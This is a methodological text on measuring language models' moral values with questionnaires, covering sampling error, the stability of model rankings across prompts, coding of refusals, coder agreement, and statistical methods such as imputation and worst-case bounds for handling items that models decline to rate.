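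√(1.0/6 + 0.25/(6 × *r*)),

where *r* is the number of runs per item. With 10 runs it is 0.41. With 100 runs it is still 0.41, because extra runs shrink only the second term, which was already tiny. A researcher who pools all the answers as if they were independent divides the total variance of 1.25 by 60 or by 600 and gets 0.14 or 0.05. With 100 runs, pooling makes the score look about nine times as precise as it is.

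Adding items reduces the error much more than repeating them. Twelve items asked once each give a standard error of 0.32, which is lower than for six items asked 100 times each, and require 12 answers instead of 600. If the questionnaire has a fixed set of items, the researcher may have to accept the larger error, but the results can still be useful. Model X averaged 4.5 on care and 2.8 on authority, and if its authority items vary as much as its care items, the difference of 1.7 has a standard error of about 0.58. That is reasonable evidence that care would score higher than authority on other items too, whereas a difference of 0.5 would not be. The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the items as a random sample, which they are not.

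Only the run variance matters when the claims are only about these six items, for example when a developer wants to know whether an update changed model X's answers to exactly these questions in exactly this format. The items are then fixed, so the first term disappears. The standard error falls from 0.06 with 10 runs to 0.02 with 100, which makes the extra runs worthwhile. More runs also help to find rare answers. An answer that occurs in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50.

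The choice of unit of analysis can decide a study's result. Didenko and colleagues gave 11 models the same scenarios in English and Russian and compared two value scores for each model, for a total of 22 comparisons. After correction for multiple testing, 11 differences were significant when they treated every response as independent, but none were when they first averaged the runs for each scenario. Averaging first is the right analysis for a claim about how language affects these values in general.

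Wordings and option orders work like items in this respect. Repeating one prompt, however many times, doesn't show how much another prompt would have changed the score. A researcher who can collect 240 answers on care could ask six items 40 times each. Asking the six items in two orders and four wordings, with five runs of each combination, also takes 240 answers and shows how much the format matters.

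### When the order of models holds but the scores move

Even if scores depend heavily on how researchers ask, comparisons between models might still hold, provided each change affects all the models in roughly the same way. Didenko and colleagues designed GYROval, published in September 2026, to test this on 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. Half concern sacred versus secular values, and half concern obedience versus emancipation, which here means personal choice, equality and a say in decisions. A model's score is the share of its answers that favour the secular or the emancipative side, from 0 to 1.

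The scenarios combine seven themes, such as family and work, with four roles: the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges another person's behaviour. The researchers ranked the models separately under each condition, and the table gives the average correlation between these rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Different themes and roles use different scenarios, so even a perfectly stable order would give a correlation below 1 in those comparisons. The second figure in each cell is the researchers' estimate of the correlation a perfectly stable order would give.

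| What changed | Models | Emancipative score: observed / if perfectly stable | Secular score: observed / if perfectly stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 11 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Language | 11 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 1.00 |
| Theme | 20 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.41 / 0.44 |
| Role | 20 | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.56 |

All of these rankings agree more than they would by chance, but the scores varied widely. The average score across all models and both kinds of value was 0.57 when the model acted as an agent and 0.80 when it judged someone else, a difference of more than a fifth of the scale. The difference between scientific and family themes was almost as large. Models at the top and bottom of the rankings kept their positions much more consistently than those in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scores, while a smaller model, T-lite, ranged from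 19th to 4th on the emancipative score.

The main study by Didenko and colleagues used a single prompt and never swapped the options. The researchers' software could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model that favoured second options would therefore score high in every role, theme and language, and its rank would be stable for a reason unrelated to its values. Didenko and colleagues mention a pilot that found no substantial order effect, but the pilot's records do not give the number of items or the size of the effect. They plan to repeat part of the study in both orders. For now, their results do not show that the ranking would hold if the wording or option order changed.

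Some conclusions still hold. With this prompt, a model at the top of the ranking very probably chooses the emancipative options more often than one at the bottom, across all the roles and themes tested. The role also affects the score, and it affects some models more than others. GigaChat 2 Max's emancipative score varied by 0.46 between roles, and DeepSeek v3.2's by only 0.07. A difference of a few places in the middle of the ranking means little. A score also means little unless the researcher reports the mix of roles and themes behind it. This affects comparisons with human averages most, because they depend on the absolute score.

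The claim that model X puts care above authority is about the order of values within one model. Didenko and colleagues tested only the order of models on a given value, so a researcher making this claim has to check directly whether care still ranks above authority when the wording, option order and role change.

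## Recording refusals and other unusable answers

Asking each item in several orders and wordings produces hundreds of replies. Some won't contain a rating, and others will contain one that may not answer the question. If the researcher drops these replies without recording them, readers can't tell whether model X's authority score of 2.8 comes from all six items or only the three it rated.

### A coding scheme

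Suppose the researcher asks model X to rate the MFQ statement "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" on a five-point scale with 3 as the midpoint. Besides ordinary ratings, the replies may fall into seven classes.

| Class | Example reply | How to record the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I'd prefer not to rate this statement." | Missing |
| "As an AI" | "As an AI, I have no views on chastity." | Missing |
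| Reasoned answer without a rating | "Chastity matters to many religious people, but I don't think it makes anyone a better person. A number would oversimplify that." | Missing, but keep the text as an answer |
| Disclaimer with a rating | "I don't have beliefs as a person does, but I'd say 2." | 2, flagged |
| Neutral midpoint | "3. People disagree about this and I don't want to take sides." | 3, flagged |
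| Format failure | "4 or 5" | Missing, unless a rule written beforehand recovers it |
| Provider block | No reply, only a notice that a content filter stopped it | Missing |

A model that explains its reasoning but declines to choose a rating has refused to answer, but this is very different from refusing to discuss the subject. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million trials and flagged 4.30% of the trials as refusals. For one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 118 of the 121 flagged replies discussed the dilemma and declined only to rate it. Anyone who saw only the count could think the model had avoided the subject. Researchers can analyse such text separately, but they shouldn't guess a rating from it, because a reply that clearly agrees with a statement could mean either 4 or 5.

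A rating that follows a disclaimer is still usable unless it answers a different question. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked models to estimate how people in each of 90 societies would rate everyday behaviour. GPT-5 sometimes declined to estimate for a particular society and gave a general figure instead, and the researchers excluded these figures. If a model asked for its own view writes that it has none but that most Americans would say 4, the 4 is unusable for the same reason.

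Neutral midpoint answers are the hardest to classify. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) counts them as invalid because they don't show which way a model leans. But the midpoint is one of the options, and a person who chooses it has answered. Removing neutral answers can also distort the score. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale in half of its runs and 5 in the other half, its average is 4, but without the neutral answers it is 5. It is safer to keep neutral answers, flag them and report the average with and without them. Any reason the model gives may show whether it holds a moderate view or is avoiding a choice.

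Many prompts ask only for a number, so the only clue that an answer is unusable is the pattern across items. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about outcomes that might affect them, such as shutdown or loss of memory. When asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes, Claude Opus 4.8 gave exactly zero in every answer that Hung could score. These answers were valid in form but did not show which outcomes the model preferred.

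Format failures often come from the researcher's software. Huang's program at first read only 12.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to questions with plus and minus signs as options, because the model had put a backslash before the sign. After a correction, it read 97.5%. In another set of questions, the program failed to read 2,400 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, all but one of which were clear but had extra formatting. The program read more answers on dilemmas where the model's views were firm, so dropping the unread answers would have made its views look firmer than they were.

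Researchers can repair such mistakes only if they have saved the raw replies. Eriksson and his co-authors discovered that their software had stored a rating for 15.6% of GPT-5's 67,340 main calls. When they read the ratings from the saved text, the differences GPT-5 estimated between societies fell from 58% to 49% of those in the human survey.

A provider block may come from a separate filter, in which case it is evidence about the product more than about the model. Connection errors are evidence about neither, so researchers can repeat those calls. But they should not repeat a refused item until the model gives a rating, because they would keep only the runs in which it happened to comply.

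### Checking the coder

The simplest program for finding refusals searches for phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared this method with human coding of 200 replies. Of the replies the search flagged, 93.0% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. On a questionnaire, searching for "as an AI" would probably also flag many usable ratings, since the phrase often introduces a disclaimer followed by a number.

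A language model given written rules usually does better, though it also makes mistakes. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a model classified replies as refusals or not, and it matched the researchers' agreed labels for 95 of 100 replies. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three models agreed with the majority of three human coders on 45 of 50. In all five disagreements, the panel labelled the reply a refusal and most of the coders did not, so the panel would have overstated the refusal rate.

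Simple agreement is misleading when refusals are rare. If 13 of 1,000 replies are refusals, a program that labels every reply "answered" is right 98.7% of the time and finds none of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. The useless program gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

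A high kappa can hide poor agreement on one class of reply. Two people sorted 500 replies for *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) and reached a kappa of 0.84. Their agreement was 97% for full refusals but 49% for partial ones. Huang found the same weakness when models did the coding. Two coders from different model families disagreed on 159 of more than 22,000 free-text replies, always about whether the reply gave a definite decision.

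The written rules for coding replies need to settle borderline cases in advance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), for example, counts a vague reply with no content as a refusal and a request for clarification as ambiguous, and it tested its rules on 100 replies before applying them to thousands more. For a questionnaire, two people should independently code a sample that contains every class, model and prompt, and report their agreement for each class. The program that codes the replies then has to match the labels they agreed on.

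People can often classify most answers themselves, since a reply that consists only of a permitted number needs no judgement and the rest may be few enough to read. Xie and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to remove invalid answers. GPT-4o was also one of the models they tested, so it screened its own answers, and they report no check against human coders.

### How common unusable answers are

Xie and colleagues gave six models 777 items from 21 psychological questionnaires. With no added instructions, an average of 70.12% of the answers were valid, ranging from 49.94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87.26% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The remaining 29.88% includes neutral answers, so it is not a refusal rate. Newer models have since replaced all six.

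Older models often refused outright. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, gave eight of them a 44-item personality questionnaire written for people. On average, the models refused 53.9% of the items when they could answer freely and 30.8% when they had to choose an option.

Several studies from 2026 report much lower rates. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), six models rated the acceptability of behaviour in short moral stories, and refusals made up 1.29% of 51,840 planned answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports 3,711 usable answers out of 3,720 to a 62-item political questionnaire. Eight of the other nine were lost to the provider's limit on how often a user can send requests, and the ninth was a reply without a number. The rate for people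 was similar in the human survey for *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), where between 0.2% and 0.8% of answers were invalid.

Not every current model answers so reliably. In Hung's study, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer every time, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 63.3% of calls. It refused 18.4% and gave a malformed answer in 14.7%. Hermes 3, an older open model, gave a usable answer in only 37.1%. Almost all of its failures were format errors, and it refused only 1.3% of calls. Hung asked about the models' own preferences, which may lead to more refusals than moral questions do. Across all eight models, 92.3% of answers were usable when the questions described the outcomes' intensity in words, but only 71.9% when they asked for an exchange rate.

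A low overall refusal rate can still damage a scale, because refusals tend to cluster on particular items. If a model always refuses one of the MFQ's 30 items and answers the rest, its refusal rate is 3.3%, but one foundation loses one of its six items. In Huang's study, most of the flagged trials came from two veterinary dilemmas. The GPT models rated both every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

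The questions that models refuse may be the most informative. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with Europeans on 47 survey questions about values and left out of its main analysis any question that at least one model always refused. The excluded questions included the two that people skipped most often. One asked where respondents stood on the political left or right, and the other asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. Leaving out such questions keeps the comparison between models fair but removes some of the most contested subjects.

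Refusal rates also change with the prompt and settings. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), one model, Mistral 8x7B, more often failed to answer when the prompt mentioned political parties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate Huang's veterinary dilemmas when its reasoning was off or set to low effort, but none when it had a fixed reasoning budget. Even with the settings unchanged, it began to refuse to rate these dilemmas between one round of data collection and the next. A refusal rate therefore describes one model version with a particular prompt and settings on particular dates.

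### Why prompts that lower refusal change the measurement

Researchers can often get more ratings by changing the prompt. Xie and colleagues told the models to play someone taking a psychological test and to answer sincerely. This raised the average share of valid answers from 70.12% to 90.40%, and GPT-4's share from 56.52% to 97.70%.

The obvious worry is that the role changes the answers as well as their number. To measure this, Xie and colleagues calculated the shift in each of 112 subscale scores:

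shift = sum of (score with the role − score without it) / (*N* × maximum score) × 100%.

The simple role raised some scores by an average of 3.3% and lowered others by an average of 2.1%. A more elaborate role, designed to get around models' safety training, produced shifts of 9.8% and 6.9% and fewer valid answers, so the simple role is better by these measures.

But *N* counts only the items that had a valid answer both with and without the role, so it leaves out the items that models first refused, which are the reason for using the role. Suppose model X rates four of the six authority items without the role, averaging 3.0. With the role, it rates the same four items 3.1 on average and the other two 1 each. The formula gives a shift of 0.1 points, or 2% of a five-point maximum, but the authority score has fallen from 3.0 to 2.4. Shifts in opposite directions also cancel within a subscale,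 so individual answers may have changed more than the averages suggest.

A better formula can't solve this, because model X gave no earlier rating to compare with the new one. The role may have revealed a view that the model's training normally stops it from stating, or it may have led the model to write what a typical test-taker would say. In either case, the model would give a rating where it used to refuse. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that added instructions of this kind inevitably introduce some bias.

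The role also changes what can be concluded from the scores, because they describe model X under an instruction that most users never give. If model X normally declines to judge people's sexual conduct, that refusal is part of how it treats its users, and a complete profile obtained with the role doesn't show it.

Rewriting the items also lowers refusal, with a similar drawback. Lee and colleagues replaced statements describing the respondent, for example as outgoing, with everyday situations in which someone asks for advice. Refusals fell to about 3% in free answers and to zero in multiple choice. The new items may well be closer to how people use models, but they measure the advice a model gives rather than how it describes itself.

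A researcher who needs the extra ratings should first run the questionnaire without the added instruction, then run it again with the instruction as a separate condition. In the second run, the researcher should calculate a separate average for the items that the model first refused. It also helps to repeat the second run with several instructions. If the ratings of those items change with each instruction, they depend mostly on the instruction. If they stay the same, they are a more reliable description of how model X answers under such instructions, though still not of its default behaviour.

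### What to report

Didenko and colleagues count the missing answers for each model and condition before averaging, then repeat their analysis with the gaps filled in to see whether the results change. Any method of estimating the missing answers requires these counts. The table shows how a researcher might report them, using invented numbers for an MFQ-2 study that presents each item 40 times. A full version would have a row for every item, split the refusals into their three classes, and give the model versions, dates and settings.

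The main problem here is that item 5 accounts for 34 of model X's 46 refusals, which the total for authority would hide. Model X rates that item 38 times with the role prompt but only four times without it, which leaves few ratings for comparison. Model Y rates nearly everything, so under the plain prompt its authority score would be based on six items and model X's on little more than five.

| Model | Prompt | Scale or item | Asked | Rated | Rated but flagged | Refused | Format failure | Blocked |
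|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Plain | Care, all six items | 240 | 236 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| X | Plain | Authority, all six items | 240 | 188 | 31 | 46 | 4 | 2 |
| X | Plain | Authority, item 5 | 40 | 4 | 3 | 34 | 0 | 2 |
| X | Role | Authority, all six items | 240 | 235 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| X | Role | Authority, item 5 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | Plain | Authority, all six items | 240 | 239 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

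## Estimating scores when answers are missing

A count of refusals shows how much of a scale is missing, but the researcher still has to decide what score to publish. Suppose model X answers four of the six purity items on the original MFQ, rating them 1, 2, 1 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, and refuses the other two. Depending on the method, its purity score could be 1.5, 1.83 or anything between 1.0 and 2.67. The choice depends mainly on how the researcher interprets a refusal.

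### What a refusal could mean

A refusal may hide an answer. Model X may have a stable tendency to rate an item about chastity at 1, but its safety training may stop it from writing that rating down. Some earlier findings fit this reading. GPT-4 answered nearly every item once Xie and colleagues told it to play a test-taker, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped refusing Huang's veterinary dilemmas when it had a fixed reasoning budget. If refusals hide answers, it makes sense to estimate the score model X would have received if it had answered all six items.

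However, a new instruction can either reveal an existing rating or create one. People sometimes skip a survey question because they have no opinion, and model X may likewise have no settled tendency in how it rates chastity. If so, there is no six-item purity score to estimate, and the sensible figure to report is the average of the four answered items, labelled as a four-item average and published with the share of items answered.

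A refusal can also express a value. Someone who declines to say how important chastity is may think that other people's sex lives are nobody else's business, and a model's refusal may reflect a similar principle. In that case, Model X has responded to all six items, but two of its responses aren't on the scale. The researcher should estimate how often it refuses each item and report that rate next to the ratings. Such a refusal shouldn't be scored as 0, because declining to judge is different from judging that chastity doesn't matter. The researcher can check for neutrality by adding an item with the opposite message, for example that people should ignore traditional ideas about chastity. A model that is neutral on principle should refuse both items. If it refuses the first and readily agrees with the second, neutrality is a poor explanation for the refusal.

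But models also refuse requests that don't seem to involve any values. In one task in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of models that judge other texts, models had to choose which of two medical passages was more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 about 5% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never, although all three saw the same prompts. The models that refused were probably reacting to the medical subject. Similarly, a model that refuses to rate chastity may be reacting to any mention of sex, and the refusal would then reveal little about its view of purity.

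The right interpretation of a missing answer may differ from item to item, and researchers often won't know what it is. They can still publish the average of the answered items, the refusal rate and a range for the full score, as long as they make clear which of these their conclusion depends on.

### Three ways for answers to go missing

If refusals hide answers, the missing ratings may differ from the visible ones. Statisticians classify missing data using a scheme that Donald Rubin proposed in 1976. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to surveys of people. Let *Y* be the rating, *X* everything else the researcher has recorded, and *R* a variable that is 1 if the rating is available and 0 if it is missing.

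Ratings are missing completely at random if *P*(*R* = 1 | *Y*, *X*) = *P*(*R* = 1), meaning every rating is equally likely to be lost. For example, a provider's request limit might cut off some calls to model X regardless of the item. The remaining ratings are then a random sample of all the ratings, so the missing ones only make the estimates less precise.

Answers are missing at random if *P*(*R* = 1 | *Y*, *X*) = *P*(*R* = 1 | *X*). The name is misleading, because the chance of losing a rating may vary a great deal, but only with things the researcher has recorded. A long questionnaire can cause answers to go missing in this way. Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, gave models a 44-item questionnaire about learning and expected that a longer version would produce many more missing answers, because the models have limited memory. Suppose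 a model often loses track near the end of a long questionnaire and leaves items unrated. If the researcher shuffles the items and records their positions, they can replace the missing ratings with ratings of the same items from earlier positions, assuming that position doesn't affect the ratings themselves.

In all other cases, ratings are missing not at random, meaning that the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been, even after the researcher accounts for all the recorded data. Model X might refuse to rate chastity whenever it would otherwise choose 0, because rejecting chastity could offend religious users. Its remaining ratings would then make it look more concerned about purity than it is.

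Refusals triggered by an item's content are probably of this last kind. The content that makes model X refuse an item also affects the rating it would give. Researchers may be able to adjust for this, since they can read the item too. If model X refused some items about sex purely because of the subject and answered others, researchers could use the answered ones to estimate the missing ratings. But it may refuse all of them, which leaves no ratings to estimate from. Developers also train models to avoid offensive answers, so whether a model refuses plausibly depends on what it would otherwise have said.

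The observed answers can't show how a model would have answered the questions it refused. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, which compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey, most models either refused questions about gender equality and gay rights or answered in favour of equal rights. The models that refused might have given the same answer as the others, or they might have refused because they would have given a different one, and the observed answers would be the same in either case.

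Repeating a question more times doesn't reveal what a model would have answered when it refused. Suppose a researcher asks model X a purity item ten times, and it answers 1 in three runs and refuses in seven. It might be refusing 70% of the time for unrelated reasons and would otherwise always answer 1, so its true average is 1.0. Or it might refuse only when it would have answered 5, so its true average is 3.8. In either case, a thousand runs would produce about 300 ratings of 1 and 700 refusals. To choose between these explanations, the researcher needs either information from outside these runs, such as the probabilities that an open model assigns to each rating before it refuses, or an assumption that readers can inspect.

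### What each method assumes

The purity score of model X is partly known. Four items out of six have an average of 1.5, and if *u* is the average that the two refused items would have received, the full score is

(4/6 × 1.5) + (2/6 × *u*) = 1.0 + *u*/3.

The methods differ in what they assume about *u*, or in how they avoid needing it.

| Method | Assumption | Purity score of model X |
|---|---|---|
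| Drop the refused items for every model | The other four items still represent purity | 1.5 |
| Average the answered items | Refused items would have received the same average, so *u* = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fill with the midpoint | A refusal is equivalent to a neutral answer, so *u* = 2.5 | 1.83 |
| Fill with the most common rating | Refused items would have received the most common rating, here a tie between 1 and 2 | 1.33 or 1.67 |
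| Multiple imputation | The missing ratings follow patterns visible in the observed data | Depends on the data used |
| Treat refusing and answering as two steps | None about *u* if the steps stay separate; otherwise, a specified link between refusing and rating | 1.5 on answered items, with a third refused; or a score that depends on the link |
| Worst-case bounds | *u* lies somewhere between 0 and 5 | 1.0 to 2.67 |

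Dropping an item for every model means that all the scores come from the same items, but the scale may no longer measure the same thing. If the two refused items are the ones about sex, the remaining items form something closer to a scale of disgust and decency, and still calling it a purity scale would be claiming too much.

Excluding questions that some models refuse also discards the answers of models that did respond. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* left out eight questions because, for each one, some model gave no answer in 20 runs. The study scores each model from 0 to 1 by how closely its answers match those of the respondents. DeepSeek V4 had answered every question, yet its score fell from 0.632 to 0.608 after the exclusions, while that of Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, from 0.746 to 0.745. The difference between the two therefore grew by about a fifth. GPT-5.2 also moved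 from just below Mistral Medium 3.5 to just above it, although these differences were small. The rule removed only questions that some model refused every time. At its high reasoning setting, Mistral Medium 3.5 still refused 11.4% of the calls on the remaining questions. The main results don't show these partial refusals because the researchers used each model's most common answer to a question.

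Averaging only the answered items keeps more data, and most software does this when told to ignore missing values. However, different models' scores then come from different items. Suppose model Y rates the six purity items 1, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 4, for an average of 2.33. Model X gives the same ratings to the first four items but refuses the last two, so it averages 1.5 and looks less concerned about purity only because of its refusals.

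When a model refuses an item only in some runs, the researcher also has to decide how much weight to give that item. Suppose model X answers four items ten times each, with ratings of 1, 2, 1 and 2 as before, and rates a fifth item 1 in three runs and refuses it in seven. The average of the five item averages is 1.40. Pooling all 43 ratings gives 1.47, because the fifth item gets less weight. The difference is small here, but pooling always gives the least weight to the items that a model refuses most, and its ratings may be most unusual on those items.

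Midpoint filling is simple but hard to justify, because it assumes that a model that won't answer is neutral. It moves every score towards the midpoint in proportion to the number of refusals. On the original MFQ, a model that refused all six purity items would score 2.5 and appear moderately concerned about purity, although 2.5 isn't an available answer to any item. The method is reasonable only if the researcher has evidence that refusals indicate neutrality, for instance if the model regularly explains them by saying that it sees merit on both sides.

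Filling with the most common rating works better when a model has answered the same item in other runs. Didenko and colleagues used this method to check the rankings of models on GYROval, their test of cultural values. In the English version, 2,658 of 148,500 replies (1.79%) contained no usable choice. Most of these were blank or unreadable, and 51 were explicit refusals. The main analysis left out the unusable replies, while a second analysis filled 1,518 of the gaps with the most common choice for the item. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and close to 0 when many rankings have nothing in common. Filling the gaps changed *W* by no more than 0.0051. The researchers ran 48 versions of the analysis in total, also varying how they averaged the runs and whether they kept scenarios with fewer than five usable replies,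 and the main conclusions held in all of them.

That is good evidence that a small number of scattered gaps did not affect the rankings, but much weaker evidence about systematic refusals. At temperature 0, a typical model made the same choice for a scenario in about 99.5% of its runs, so filling a gap with the usual choice mostly repeated the existing data. In 38 cases, a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 runs. These cases account for 1,140 replies, exactly the number that the second analysis left unfilled, presumably because there was no common choice to fill them with. The check therefore doesn't cover scenarios for which a model's choice was entirely unknown. It also covers only the rankings, so anyone who wants to interpret the scores would need to repeat the check on the scores.

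### Multiple imputation

Filling a gap with a single number has a further problem, which is that the analysis then treats the number as a real answer. Multiple imputation is the standard remedy in survey research. A statistical model predicts each missing answer from the observed ones, and the researcher draws several plausible values for it, which produces several completed datasets. In a common version, predictive mean matching, each drawn value is an actual answer from a respondent with a similar prediction. The researcher analyses every dataset separately and averages the results. The variance of the final estimate is

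*T* = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*) × *B*,

where *m* is the number of datasets, *W* is the average variance within them and *B* is the variance of the estimates between them. If the missing answers are hard to predict, the datasets differ, *B* is large and the final estimate has a suitably wide margin of error.

Standard versions of the method assume that answers are missing at random. Holtdirk and colleagues used 140 questions from American opinion surveys to test how much this assumption matters. For each question, they took 500 people who had answered it, deleted half of the answers, and estimated how strongly the opinion was related to political ideology. Because they had deleted the answers themselves, they could check how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

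| How answers went missing | Intervals containing the true value, using only complete answers | The same, after multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| At random, depending on ideology | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Not at random, depending on the answer itself | 88.6% | 88.4% |

Imputation repaired the damage when answers were missing at random, but it made no difference to coverage when they were missing not at random, as is likely with refusals. The percentages can't be carried over to moral profiles, for two reasons. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which this kind of missingness does the most harm, which makes the last row look worse. However, they were also estimating a relationship between two variables, which they point out can stay unbiased even if the missingness depends on one of them. If high ratings are missing from a scale, its average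 rating will be too low.

Researchers can also ask another language model to predict the missing ratings, which Holtdirk and colleagues tried for the human respondents. They gave their stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, the answers of 100 similar people before each prediction. Its intervals contained the true value 90.6%, 88.2% and 87.5% of the time in the same three situations. At best, it performed about as well as the ordinary statistical methods, and it needed hundreds of times as much computation.

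Imputation is also harder when a study covers only one language model. Survey software can estimate missing answers to a question from the hundreds of people who did answer it, but model X is only one respondent, and its other runs of the same item may be of little use. If the only ratings are three 1s, imputation from these runs will fill every gap with 1, all the completed datasets will be identical, and *B* will be zero. The result will look certain even though the true average could be as high as 3.8.

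The researcher could instead estimate the missing answers from those of other respondents. Using people's answers assumes that purity items correlate in model X as they do in people, which may be part of what the study is testing. Using other models' answers assumes that models that rate chastity resemble those that refuse, which seems doubtful if refusal depends on the view a model would otherwise express. Multiple imputation is therefore most useful for gaps with a known technical cause, such as provider limits or failures that depend on an item's position.

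### Treating refusing and answering as two steps

A researcher can also leave the gaps unfilled and study separately whether model X rates an item and which rating it gives when it does. For the item that it refuses in seven runs out of ten, the researcher would report a refusal rate of 70% and an average rating of 1 when it answers. This method suits the view that refusals express a value, because it reports them as behaviour rather than as missing data. It also separates effects that a single score would mix. For example, a change of wording might change how often model X refuses without changing the ratings it gives, or the reverse.

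If the two steps are kept separate, the researcher doesn't have to assume anything about the missing ratings, but also gets no six-item score. To get one, the researcher has to link the steps, for example by assuming that the more likely model X is to refuse an item, the lower the rating it would have given. A selection model can be used to estimate the strength of this link. To trust the estimate, the researcher needs either a factor known to change the chance of refusal without changing the rating, or an assumption about the shape of the distribution of ratings. Good candidates for such a factor are scarce. Role instructions and reasoning settings change refusal rates, but either might also change the ratings.

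Counting refusals as responses can make a model look more reliable than it is. Bellibatlu and colleagues studied how often a model gives the same verdict when a researcher rewords the instruction. They considered treating refusal as a third verdict, but rejected the idea because a model that refused everything would have appeared perfectly consistent. The same would happen on a questionnaire, so it is better to calculate the stability of refusals and the stability of ratings separately.

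### Worst-case bounds

Bounds do without a guess about *u*. The researcher sets every missing rating to the lowest value on the scale, calculates the score, and then does the same with the highest. For the purity scale of model X:

- lowest possible score: (1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 1.0
- highest possible score: (1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 5) / 6 = 2.67

The full score must lie in this range, whatever the model would have answered to the items it refused. Suppose that model X answered all six care items and scored 4.0. Its care score is then at least 1.33 higher than its purity score. But if another model answered every purity item and scored 2.0, the researcher can't tell which model scores higher on purity, because 2.0 lies inside model X's range. The published averages, 1.5 for model X and 2.0 for the other model, would have suggested that the other model scores higher.

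The width of the range is easy to work out in advance. Let *S* be the sum of the observed ratings, *k* the number of items, *r* the number refused, and *a* and *b* the lowest and highest ratings. The bounds are (*S* + *ra*)/*k* and (*S* + *rb*)/*k*, and the difference between them is

(*r*/*k*) × (*b* − *a*),

which is the refused share times the range of the scale. Here it is 2/6 × 5 = 1.67. The observed ratings determine where the range lies but not how wide it is.

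The same calculation works for the runs of a single item. The item that model X rated 1 in three runs and refused in seven has a lowest possible average of 3/10 = 0.3 and a highest of (3 + 35)/10 = 3.8. This range covers most of the scale, whereas averaging only the available ratings would give a single score of 1. If this item replaced one of the two fully refused ones, the purity score could be anywhere from 1.05 to 2.47, a slightly narrower range than before because three more ratings are known.

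Bounds are more useful when a model refuses less. In the invented MFQ-2 results for model X in the previous section, 52 of the 240 authority ratings and four of the 240 care ratings were missing. If the available ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, average 2.8 for authority and 4.5 for care, the authority score lies between 2.41 and 3.28 and the care score is at least 4.44. Model X therefore rates care above authority even if every missing authority rating is counted as a 5 and every missing care rating as a 1. The bounds allow only for missing answers, so the researcher still has to consider the choice of items, the wording and the order of the options.

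The usual complaint about worst-case bounds is that they are too wide, since a model that rates four purity items 1 or 2 is unlikely to rate the other two 5. A researcher who agrees can narrow the range by adding an assumption and stating it. If the refused purity items would have been rated no higher than the midpoint, the highest possible score is 1.83. Midpoint filling gives the same number, but using it as an upper limit requires a much weaker assumption.

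It is often more informative to report what the missing answers would have to be to change the conclusion. Model X's purity score is 1.0 + *u*/3, where *u* is the average score it would have given the refused items, so it reaches the other model's 2.0 only if *u* is 3. Readers can then judge whether a model that never went above 2 on the other four items would have averaged 3 on the refused ones. This takes one sentence to report and is more useful than a bare average or a range that rules out very little.

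### When the wording changes who answers

Missing answers also cause problems in studies that compare wordings, because a change of wording can affect whether the model answers as well as what it answers. Suppose that under one wording model X always rates an item, choosing 1 in half of the runs and 4 in the other half, for an average of 2.5. Under a second wording it has the same tendencies but refuses whenever it would have chosen 1. The visible average rises to 4, and a researcher who analyses only the answered runs will conclude that the second wording makes model X place more weight on purity. The bounds for the second wording are 2.0 and 4.5, a range that includes 2.5, so they correctly show that the ratings may not have changed.

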